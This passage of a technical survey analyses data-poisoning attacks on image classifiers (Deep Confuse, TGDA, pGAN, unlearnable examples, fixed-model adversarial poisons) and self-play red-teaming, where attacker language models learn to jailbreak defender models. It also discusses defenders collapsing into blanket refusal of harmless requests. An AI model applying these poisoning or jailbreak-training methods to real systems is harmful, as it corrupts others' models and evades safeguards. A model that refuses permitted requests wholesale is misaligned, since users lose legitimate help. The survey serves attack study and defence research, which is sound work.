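Adversarial training can also protect a victim. Hapuarachchi and Xiong used it with a bound of 4/255 on the noisy CIFAR-10 images and obtained 84.9% accuracy, about the same as with clean images. Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on features that a small perturbation can change, including the generator's signal.

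### What the decoupling fixes

The design of Deep Confuse fixes two problems, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. First, the noise stays fixed while the classifier trains, so each recorded run is one that a real victim could follow. Under direct alternation, the classifier would have trained on changing noise patterns that no real victim would encounter. Second, each trial uses new random weights, so the generator cannot rely on the weaknesses of one starting point.

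The experiments also show that the method can produce a generator that works against newly trained victims, but not that the generator converged. Feng and colleagues say they repeat the trials until convergence, but they fix the number at 500 and do not report how the generator changed from trial to trial. The released weights have "best" in their file names, so they may come from the most effective trial rather than the last one.

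It is also unclear whether the ten repetitions included retraining the generator. Feng and colleagues' code release lists a training time of five to seven days on one GPU for CIFAR-10, and van Vlijmen and colleagues needed ten days. Training ten generators would therefore have taken at least 50 GPU-days, so probably only the victims were retrained. If so, the reported standard deviations do not measure how much results vary between generators. Later methods, such as the one in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), avoid alternation by attacking a fixed, pretrained network.

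Freezing one network while the other trains does not guarantee convergence. In the two-feature game, each player stayed fixed while the other found its best response, and the pair still cycled. The low learning rate of Deep Confuse's generator, $10^{-4}$, may contribute as much to stability as the frozen copy does.

Nor does direct alternation always fail on this type of problem. In the mean-estimation example, suppose the attacker can shift the data by at most $\epsilon$. The victim takes one step, and the generator then follows the gradient through that step:

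$$u'=(1-\alpha)u+\alpha\xi,\qquad \xi'=\mathrm{clip}(\xi+\beta\alpha u').$$

In the game $xy$, the two players affect each other with opposite signs, so they circle the solution. Here both effects are positive, so each player moves the other in its own direction. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, almost every run ends with the shift at $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, which is the most damage the attacker can do. Neural networks may behave differently, but the example shows that the bilevel objective alone does not make direct alternation unstable.

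One possible cause of instability is the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit. A generator can keep raising it by making the victim more confident in its wrong answers. Liu and colleagues measured this effect while training a similar generator with their own algorithm. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the classifier's weights diverged and was about 100 times larger than with a bounded loss. Clipping limited its size, but the classifier's training loss still did not converge. This is only indirect evidence about Deep Confuse, because their algorithm also uses that gradient to update the classifier, whereas Deep Confuse uses it only to update the generator.

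If unbounded loss was the problem, restarting the classifier may have helped more than freezing the generator. Each restart returns the classifier to small random weights, which limits how confident it can become before the trial ends. Testing this would require running the method with each technique alone, but Feng and colleagues report results only for the two together.

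## Poisoning with and without the victim's response in the gradient

Deep Confuse estimates the victim's response to its noise from a single training step. Other poisoning methods compute much more of the response or none of it, and some that compute none do more damage than Deep Confuse.

### What a short horizon misses

Suppose a victim with one weight minimises $B=\tfrac h2(\theta-\xi)^2$, where the attacker chooses $\xi$ and $h$ is the curvature. A fully trained victim ends at $\theta^*=\xi$, so the exact response $d\theta^*/d\xi$ is 1 for every $h$. With learning rate $\alpha$, one training step is

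$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\alpha h)\,\theta_k+\alpha h\,\xi.$$

Differentiating through $K$ steps from a fixed starting weight gives

$$\frac{d\theta_K}{d\xi}=1-(1-\alpha h)^K.$$

The table shows this estimate for $\alpha=0.01$.

| Unrolled steps | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Exact response | 1 | 1 |

With a short horizon, the estimate is too small by a factor that varies with the curvature in each direction, so it also points the attacker in the wrong direction. A higher learning rate for the generator would correct the estimate only if the factor were the same in every direction.

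For example, suppose a victim has one weight with each curvature, and the clean loss rises by $\theta_1+3\theta_2$. An attacker who can move $\xi$ a distance of 1 does best by pushing mainly on the second weight, which raises the loss by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The one-step gradient is $(0.1,\,0.003)$, so an attacker who follows it pushes almost entirely on the first weight and raises the loss by only 1.09. Following the gradient through 100 unrolled steps raises the loss by 1.79.

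These losses assume that the victim trains to completion. If the victim stopped after 100 steps from known starting weights, the 100-step estimate would be exact. The bias comes from computing the estimate over fewer steps than the victim trains for.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found a related problem in tuning learning rates. A short horizon favours schedules that quickly reduce the loss where curvature is high and then make little progress where curvature is low. The bias requires both noisy gradients and uneven curvature in that setting, whereas uneven curvature is enough in the poisoning example.

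### What it costs to compute more of the response

To differentiate through $K$ steps, an attacker normally stores the victim's weights at each step. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights at four bytes each, storing 100 steps takes about 4.5 GB, not counting activations.

Truncated back-propagation trains the victim for many steps but saves memory by differentiating through only the last $K$. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) proves that the error from truncation shrinks exponentially in $K$ if the training loss is strongly convex near the final weights. If the loss is strongly convex everywhere, *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a bound proportional to $(1-\alpha\mu)^K/(\alpha\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature.

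Exponential decay can still be slow. In the quadratic example, the missing fraction of a fully trained victim's response is $(1-\alpha h)^K$, which takes 44 steps to fall to 1% when the curvature is 10 and about 4,600 when it is 0.1. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that truncation causes significant bias in large problems when memory allows only a small $K$. It proposes an unbiased estimator built from forward gradients, which track derivatives along random directions while the victim trains. The estimator avoids storing the training run but adds sampling noise.

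Implicit differentiation uses the response formula with the inverse Hessian, and gives exactly 1 for both curvatures in the example. It needs only the final weights, so its memory use does not grow with the length of training. However, storing the full Hessian of the same ResNet-18 would take about 500 TB. The conjugate gradient method avoids this by solving $Hv=\nabla_\theta A$ using only products of $H$ with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary gradients. If all the curvatures are positive, the method needs at most one iteration per distinct curvature in exact arithmetic, so two iterations are enough for the two-weight victim. A neural network has far more distinct curvatures, so practitioners stop early.

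Unrolling and implicit differentiation are closely related. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews a proof that, for a fully trained victim, unrolling $K$ steps amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with

$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H)^j.$$

As $K$ grows, this sum approaches $H^{-1}$ if $H$ has only positive curvatures and the learning rate is small enough.

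In practice, implicit differentiation can have much the same bias as unrolling. The usual fix for a singular Hessian is to add a constant $c$ to every curvature, which changes the response in the example to $h/(h+c)$. With $c=1$, the two responses are 0.91 and 0.091, close to those from 100 unrolled steps.

### Total gradient descent-ascent

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses implicit differentiation to train a generator. Its attacker can only add poisoned images, usually numbering 3% of the training set, whereas Deep Confuse alters the victim's existing data. The victim's loss $B$ covers the clean and poisoned images together, and the attacker's score $A$ is the loss on separate clean validation images.

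As in the Deep Confuse problem, plain gradient descent-ascent gives the generator a zero gradient. Their method, total gradient descent-ascent (TGDA), uses the response gradient instead:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta B,\qquad \xi\leftarrow\xi-\eta_\xi\,\nabla^2_{\xi\theta}B\;H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A.$$

The minus sign in the second update comes from the response formula, so the step still increases the attacker's score. Lu and colleagues compute $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$ with conjugate gradients. They describe TGDA as the limit of unrolling infinitely many steps, but it evaluates the formula at the victim's current weights, which may be far from an optimum.

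The attack has three stages:

1. Train the generator as an autoencoder that reproduces its input images, and train the classifier on clean data.
2. Alternate between one TGDA step for the generator and 20 gradient steps for the classifier. The generator receives an image and its label, and changes only the image.
3. Generate the poisoned images, add them to the clean data and train a new classifier from scratch.

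The table compares TGDA with two methods that unroll a limited number of steps, the back-gradient attack on MNIST and MetaPoison on CIFAR-10. It gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points and, in brackets, the attack's running time in hours.

| Dataset and victim | Clean accuracy | Limited unrolling | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 2.53 (27) | 2.79 (1.1) |
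| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 0.37 (239) | 1.50 (15) |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 0.09 (2,153) | 1.11 (75) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 1.13 (35) | 4.29 (42) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 2.05 (108) | 5.54 (162) |

TGDA did more damage in every case, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer horizon. MetaPoison unrolls two steps and averages over 24 models, but it was designed to make a victim misclassify particular images, not to lower overall accuracy. Much of the back-gradient attack's running time comes from optimising its poisoned images one at a time, whereas TGDA ran on eight GPUs in parallel on CIFAR-10.

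The damage is modest for the effort. On MNIST, the attacker added 3% more images, and accuracy fell by less than 3%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they would like a much larger effect, and that TGDA still takes a lot of computation for networks such as ResNet-18.

### How often each side should update

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps each side takes before the other moves. These are the falls in MNIST accuracy, in points:

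| Generator steps | Classifier steps | Logistic regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

In the first row, the classifier keeps its clean weights, and the attack barely works even though the generator uses the response formula. A likely reason is that the response gradient nearly vanishes at weights trained on clean data. The formula is therefore of little use if the generator evaluates it only on a model that has never been trained on poisoned data.

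The best schedule gives the generator 20 steps for each classifier step. This is surprising because the theory of strongly convex followers implies that the classifier should move faster. Lu and colleagues suggest that the attacker's problem needs the extra steps, but this schedule takes ten times as much computation as their default. When both sides took 20 steps, the attack was weaker than when either side took one, so the results don't give a simple rule for the ratio.

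Restarting each classifier update from the clean pretrained weights did not help either, and the damage fell to 2.41 points for logistic regression, 1.27 for the three-layer network and 0.80 for the convolutional one. Deep Confuse instead restarts from new random weights and trains for a whole run, so this test does not show that Deep Confuse's restarts are harmful. The generator's starting weights mattered more. Without autoencoder pretraining, the damage to the three victims was only 0.26, 0.57 and 0.41 points.

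### A poisoning GAN with three players

Another way to avoid the response gradient is to give the generator a score that it can change directly. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, do this with a generator, a discriminator and a classifier, and call the method pGAN. The generator turns random noise $z$ into poisoned images that all carry a label $y$ chosen by the attacker. The classifier minimises a mixture of two losses,

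$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(g_\xi(z)),y)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y_x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a clean image with label $y_x$ and $\lambda$ is the share of poison in training. The generator minimises

$$a\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(g_\xi(z)))\big]-(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(g_\xi(z)),y)\big].$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator $D$ classifies as genuine, and the second rewards images that the current classifier gets wrong. A larger $a$ makes the poison harder to detect but less damaging.

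The generator's gradient treats the classifier's weights as fixed, so it omits the term for how those weights respond to the poison. That term would be zero at the classifier's optimum, as in Danskin's theorem, because the generator maximizes the same training loss that the classifier minimizes. But the loss on poisoned images is only a proxy for the damage to accuracy on clean ones. The loss and the damage rise together if the classifier is too simple to fit both sets of images, because the poison then pulls its weights away from those that suit the clean data. A flexible network may be able to fit the poison without becoming less accurate on clean images.

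In their image experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues update the discriminator and the classifier four times each for every generator update. They say pGAN can be difficult to train and prone to mode collapse, in which the generator makes only a few kinds of image. They use standard GAN techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation to reduce these problems. They cannot stop training when the discriminator's accuracy reaches 50%, because effective poison should remain somewhat different from genuine data.

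The main experiment used a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 5s in MNIST, with poisoned images labelled as 5s. The defender first removed outliers. With $a=0.1$, the test error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when poison made up 40% of the training data. The outlier detector rejected a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the genuine ones. A more focused attack on a ten-digit classifier needed much less poison. Replacing 4% of the training data raised the share of 3s classified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, with only a slight increase in overall error.

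Lu and colleagues compared pGAN with TGDA on MNIST. The table also includes their test of TGDA in which both players share the training loss. The table lists the drop in accuracy in points, with negative numbers where accuracy rose.

| Victim | Shared training loss | pGAN | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 2.52 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network | −0.03 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | −0.42 | 0.74 | 1.11 |

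pGAN, which doesn't use a response gradient, did two-thirds to three-quarters as much damage as TGDA against the neural networks. The response gradient therefore seems useful, but less important than TGDA's lead over the unrolled attacks suggests.

The gap between the first two columns is harder to explain, because pGAN also uses a shared training loss. pGAN's discriminator may help by keeping the poison close to genuine images, so that a classifier cannot easily fit the poison without changing its predictions on clean data. The shared-loss results may also be unreliable, because the two neural-network figures are identical to those Lu and colleagues list for an older method, the Min-max attack, and so may not come from the generator.

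### Noise that lowers the training loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, replace the attacker's maximisation with a minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The noise $\delta$ minimizes a surrogate classifier's loss on each training image. A victim that later trains on these images can reach a low loss by learning from the noise alone, as with Deep Confuse.

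In this problem, the surrogate and the noise are both updated to lower the same loss. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every update lowers this loss, which cannot go below zero, so alternating updates cannot cycle. Huang and colleagues train the surrogate for a fixed number of steps, update all the noise with PGD to lower the loss, and repeat until the surrogate's error rate is below a threshold.

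The min-min problem has solutions that are useless to the attacker. For example, a surrogate with zero loss on clean images, paired with no noise, is an optimal solution. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the surrogate's training between noise updates. The update schedule affects whether training reaches a solution, as it does in a min-max game, and also whether that solution does any harm.

With pixel changes limited to 8/255, training a ResNet-18 on the altered CIFAR-10 images instead of clean ones reduced its accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 19.9%. Accuracy also fell from 96.0% to 8.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and from 71.0% to 14.8% on CIFAR-100. Adding the same noise pattern to every image in a class reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy further, to 16.4%.

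Random patterns that haven't been optimised against any model can also work if each class has its own. In Huang and colleagues' tests, such patterns stopped the victim from learning useful features after about the fifteenth epoch, although a victim could avoid the effect by stopping training earlier. A strong association between the noise and the label can therefore produce much of the poisoning effect, even if the attacker doesn't predict how the victim will respond.

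### Poison made against a fixed model

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* drops the bilevel problem in a different way. It trains one classifier on clean data, freezes its weights $\theta_0$ and solves an ordinary attack problem for each training image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta),y).$$

The victim then trains on the attacked images with their original labels. A class-targeted version moves every image in one class toward the same wrong class. Both versions use 250 steps of PGD, and neither trains a generator or updates the classifier.

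The table gives the percentage accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. TensorClog is designed to make the victim's gradients vanish. Gradient alignment selects noise whose training gradient points in a direction that would harm the victim.

| Noise added to the training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56 |
| Random noise | 90.52 |
| TensorClog | 84.24 |
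| Gradient alignment | 53.67 |
| Deep Confuse | 31.10 |
| Min-min noise | 19.85 |
| Attack on a fixed model | 6.25 |

The lead over Deep Confuse may be smaller than it looks, because van Vlijmen and colleagues' test of Deep Confuse left a ResNet-18 with only 13.3% accuracy. The 6.25% also comes from one of the more effective poisoned datasets. According to an appendix, untargeted noise can be much weaker when PGD starts from a different point. The more stable class-targeted version gave 7.25%, so the fixed-model attack still beats Deep Confuse.

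The difference between the two versions is much larger on the full ImageNet dataset. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 36.6% with untargeted noise and to 1.5% with class-targeted noise. Untargeted attacks tend to push images into a small number of classes, which may mislead the victim less about the other classes.

The proposed explanation is that the noise contains real features of the wrong class. If pictures of dogs carry features of cats but keep the label "dog", the victim learns to associate those features with the label "dog" and then misclassifies clean pictures of cats. Two tests support this. The victim fitted 99.99% of its poisoned training images but classified only 6.16% of the clean originals correctly. Replacing the labels with the frozen model's predictions raised the victim's accuracy on clean test images to 75.7%.

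Huang and colleagues had tested the same kind of noise, using 20 PGD steps, and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning when each image had its own perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the victim's accuracy fell from 76.4% with a single-step attack to 16.5% with 50 steps, 9.9% with 100 and 6.3% with 250. Too few steps may therefore explain the earlier result, although an unlucky starting point or the lack of data augmentation during the attack could also have contributed.

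### When the simpler objectives win

The simpler methods do best when the attacker controls the entire training set, because the victim then has no clean images to correct the false association. In Lu and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this advantage disappears quickly once the training set includes clean images. The shared-loss column gives results for the simplified form of TGDA that they used when replacing a large part of the training set.

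| Poisoned share | Min-min noise | TGDA, shared loss | Full TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, added to clean data | 94.76 | not given | 89.41 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.22 | not given |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.85 | not given |
| 80% | 86.85 | 85.77 | not given |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.65 | not given |

With all the images poisoned, the simplified version did slightly more damage than min-min noise and took only 1.8 hours to train. But its perturbations had no explicit size limit, which gave it an advantage.

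When 20% of the data was left clean, both simple methods almost stopped working. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on the clean 20% alone and obtained 84.3% accuracy, and adding the poisoned images raised this slightly. The fixed-model attack has the same limit. With 20% clean data, a victim reached 88.2% accuracy with the poison and 87.9% without it.

Full TGDA lowered accuracy more with 3% poison than either simple method did with 60%. When most of the data are clean, a flexible victim can learn from them and still fit the poison. To do damage, the poison must shift the weights in a direction that hurts predictions on clean images, and the response gradient estimates that direction. The extra computation is therefore easiest to justify when most of the data are clean.

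The bilevel objective is to find noise that makes a trained victim fail on clean images. On fully poisoned data, the fixed-model attack does this better than Deep Confuse at almost the same pixel bound, probably because Deep Confuse solves its bilevel problem badly rather than because the objective is wrong. Its one-step horizon is biased, and a single generator may not be able to represent the noise that PGD can find separately for each image. Gradient alignment also did worse than the fixed-model attack, even though it uses an approximation of the victim's training.

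The fixed-model approach also takes much less compute. A typical experiment on CIFAR-10 took about six hours on four GPUs, or one GPU-day, compared with five to seven GPU-days for Deep Confuse. Using a pretrained model and a single PGD run per image reduces the compute by a further factor of about eight.

### Victims that train differently

The attacker calculates a response gradient for one assumed victim. If the real victim uses adversarial training, its loss $B$ is different, and even an accurate estimate of how an ordinarily trained victim responds may be a poor guide. The simpler methods have the same weakness. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a victim trained on the class-targeted fixed-model poison from 7.25% to 83.0%, and Huang and colleagues report 79% accuracy for adversarial training on min-min noise.

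*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds by training a noise generator for a victim that uses adversarial training. Ordinary min-min noise makes the training loss small, but an adversarial perturbation can raise it again, so the victim still has something to learn. The new objective lowers the loss after that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_u\|\le\epsilon_u}\;\max_{\|\delta_a\|\le\epsilon_a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_u+\delta_a),y)\big].$$

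Here $\delta_u$ is the protective noise and $\delta_a$ is the perturbation the victim adds during training. The players' objectives conflict again, so the argument that rules out cycling in the min-min problem no longer applies.

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports that this method and a later one, SEM, work only when the victim's adversarial-training bound is less than half the bound on the protective noise. A victim can therefore defeat them by training with a larger bound, though this somewhat lowers its model's clean accuracy. The paper proposes its own noise and claims the best results so far under adversarial training.

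*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy for a victim model trained adversarially on its protected images, 21.5% lower than after training on the originals. The baseline appears to be standard training on clean data. Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean images, so the protective noise probably accounts for only part of the gap. A classifier with 74.5% accuracy may also still be useful to a data thief.

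Pretrained victims also depart from the attacker's assumptions, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) focuses on the vulnerability this creates in unlearnable examples. All the victims in the comparison of six kinds of noise started from random weights. A pretrained victim starts with useful features, so it can rely less on the noise. That may be one reason Hapuarachchi and Xiong's pretrained ResNet-50 withstood Deep Confuse better than most victims that other groups trained from scratch.

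## Attacker and defender language models trained in turn

When the target is a language model, the generator can be a second language model that writes prompts. Researchers usually call the generator the attacker and the target the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which uses one model in both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which trains two separate models at the same time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, the only one of the three that strictly alternates between training the attacker and training the defender.

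### Learning from rewards

An image generator can learn from the target's gradients because a small change to a pixel makes a small change to the loss. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so it cannot change by a small amount. The attacker gives each possible next token a probability and samples one, and no gradient passes through the sampling. The defender also samples its reply, which a judge model then scores. Adversarial Example Games approximated the gradient through one sampled choice, but a prompt can contain hundreds of such choices. The attacker may also lack access to the target's weights, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues train an attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

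Policy-gradient methods need only the scores. Let $g_\xi(p\mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $p$ when given request $s$, and let $R$ be its reward after the defender replies. Because $\nabla g=g\,\nabla\log g$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\xi\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\xi\log g_\xi(p\mid s)\big].$$

The attacker estimates this gradient by sampling prompts, then raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1, but it can make the estimate less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. The formula treats the defender as fixed, so it leaves out the response gradient.

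Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline from several attempts at the same request. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If one of eight attempts gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have $-0.38$. If all eight get the same reward, AdvGRPO sets their advantages to zero, and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives rewards of 0.01 and 0 almost the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so GRPO can amplify small errors in the judge's scores.

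### The KL penalty

All three systems penalise a model for moving away from a frozen reference copy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(g_\xi/g_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the text the model generates. Training maximises $\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The penalty helps keep the text readable.

A penalty of this kind can also damp cycling. In the game $xy$, suppose each player pays a cost of $\beta/2$ times the square of its own number. A simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from the solution by

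$$(1-\eta\beta)^2+\eta^2,$$

which is below 1 for any positive learning rate $\eta$ less than $2\beta/(1+\beta^2)$. With $\beta=\eta=0.1$, the distance falls to 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps instead of growing. If the penalty pulls the players toward some other point, the run converges just as fast, but to a point slightly away from the original solution.

The KL penalty acts on the probabilities of texts rather than directly on the weights, so this calculation does not guarantee that two language models will converge. But it suggests why training may converge more readily with the penalty than without it.

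### Blanket refusal

If every training prompt is harmful and the reward measures only safety, the defender can get the maximum reward by refusing everything. No attack then succeeds, so the attacker's success rewards are all equal and give it nothing to learn from. This is an equilibrium of the game, but the defender is useless because it also refuses harmless requests.

All three systems therefore include harmless requests. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker also rewrites these requests to look suspicious and is rewarded if the defender refuses them. AdvGRPO takes half of the defender's training requests from a harmless dataset and scores the replies for helpfulness. Its attacker does not rewrite these requests, so its defender may see fewer harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

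Paulus and colleagues tested an earlier method, LifelongSA, that comes close to this degenerate solution. It freezes one model while fine-tuning the other for two rounds, and retrains the defender from scratch each time. They used WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. Attacks on LifelongSA's Llama 3 defender succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the defender answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests.

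### Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, an instruction tells the shared model which role to play. The attacker rewrites a request while trying to preserve its meaning, and the defender answers. In each role, the model reasons privately before producing the text that the other role sees. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the defender receives the rest unchanged.

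A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the defender refused. Let $h$ be the reward for avoiding a harmful reply and $r$ the reward for deciding correctly whether to refuse. The table gives the defender's combined reward, and the attacker's reward is the negative of that.

| Defender's reply | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $h+r$ | $h-r$ |
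| Safe answer | $h-r$ | $h+r$ |
| Harmful answer | $-h-r$ | $-h+r$ |

Both roles also get a reward for following the output format, and the attacker gets another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless. These extra rewards are not zero-sum.

The model learns from both roles in the same update. Training uses REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that normalises advantages over a batch instead of over repeated attempts at one request. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise each role's advantages separately so that one model could learn from opposite rewards.

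Sharing weights between the two players can interfere with learning. In the game $xy$, if both players use the same number $w$, one player's update subtracts $\eta w$ and the other's adds it, so $w$ never changes. A language model has many weights and a different instruction for each role, so the updates need not cancel. Paulus and colleagues still object to sharing, because a model that will write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is unsafe as a defender.

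### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's replies are safe at a Nash equilibrium. They assume that an unsafe reply earns $-1$, a safe one earns at least 0, and a plain refusal earns exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful.

Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would hold the defender's reward to $-1$, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be no higher. But the defender could raise its reward to 0 by refusing everything while the attacker's strategy stayed the same, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

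The zero-reward assumption gives the defender a safe fallback for every prompt. In the reward table above, refusing everything earns at least $h-r$, while a harmful answer earns at most $-h+r$. The same proof therefore works if $h>r$, meaning that avoiding harm has more weight than deciding correctly whether to refuse. If $r>h$, refusing a harmless request can earn less than answering it harmfully, and this proof fails.

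The extra rewards in the training objective also complicate the guarantee. Liu and colleagues treat them as approximations to constraints on each player, and claim the theorem applies to the constrained game "verbatim". But one of their example constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the fallback used in the proof. For the proof to work, some other permitted defender would have to be safe on every prompt. The attacker must also be able to send the same prompt every time, which may conflict with the requirement to preserve each request's meaning.

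The theorem is weaker for a defender that samples its replies. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to a prompt 10% of the time, earning −1, and otherwise earned 1, its average reward for that prompt would be 0.8. It could therefore satisfy the theorem's condition on the average reward while giving unsafe replies.

The proof extends to approximate equilibria. If neither player can gain more than $\delta$ by changing its strategy alone, the defender's average reward on every prompt is at least $-2\delta$. However, computing $\delta$ would require finding the best possible attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not show that training reaches one.

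### Attack diversity in Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against the fixed defender wrote increasingly similar prompts, even when the original requests varied. When its attacks were classified into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and semantic diversity, measured using sentence embeddings, was 17.8% higher.

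A fixed defender never learns to resist an attack that works, so the attacker can keep using it. In self-play, that attack earns less reward as the defender improves, which encourages the attacker to try others. But when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from self-play, the attacks were less diverse than with a fixed defender.

In training curves averaged over three runs, the defender does badly at first, then improves as the attacker's success declines. A defender trained on a fixed set of prompts almost stopped giving harmful replies to the attacks used in training, but was less robust than the self-play defender on several separate tests. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. Both versions also had supervised training to preserve general abilities.

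For the 7-billion-parameter model, self-play lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 56.6% to 48.9%, but it made almost no difference on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with precomputed attacks. The HarmBench rates were 15.9% for fixed prompts and 16.1% for self-play.

Self-play could also push a model toward blanket refusal. Without private reasoning or the extra supervised training, a Llama 3.1 defender answered 52.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 98.4% before training. With both, it answered 93.6%.

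### AdvGame's two objectives

AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights and rewards that are not exact opposites. The defender is trained to comply with harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker is trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones.

Paulus and colleagues give the attacker and defender separate objectives. If the attacker's reward were just the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which earns the defender a low reward because it is neither a good deflection nor a useful answer. Under separate objectives, gibberish helps neither side.

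They argue that the KL penalties give the game a unique equilibrium, because the defender has one best distribution of replies to each prompt, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one best response to that defender. But in this argument the defender's reply can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt.

This missing information can create a cycle. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ambiguous prompt. If the defender answers that prompt, the attacker does best by using it only for harmful requests. The defender's best response is then to refuse it. Once the defender refuses, the attacker does best by using it only for harmless requests, so the defender should answer it again. The KL penalty may damp this cycle by preventing either side from switching completely,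 but the uniqueness argument does not rule the cycle out.

### Learning from preferences

AdvGame's main version uses direct preference optimization (DPO). A judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. For the defender's reply to prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

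where $\pi_\theta$ gives the defender's probabilities, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the reference model's and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. Lowering this loss makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The attacker's loss has the same form, but compares two prompts.

The judge compares prompts using the better of the defender's two replies to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. This resembles the look-ahead steps that converge in the game $xy$, although the improvement comes from selecting a reply rather than updating the defender's weights.

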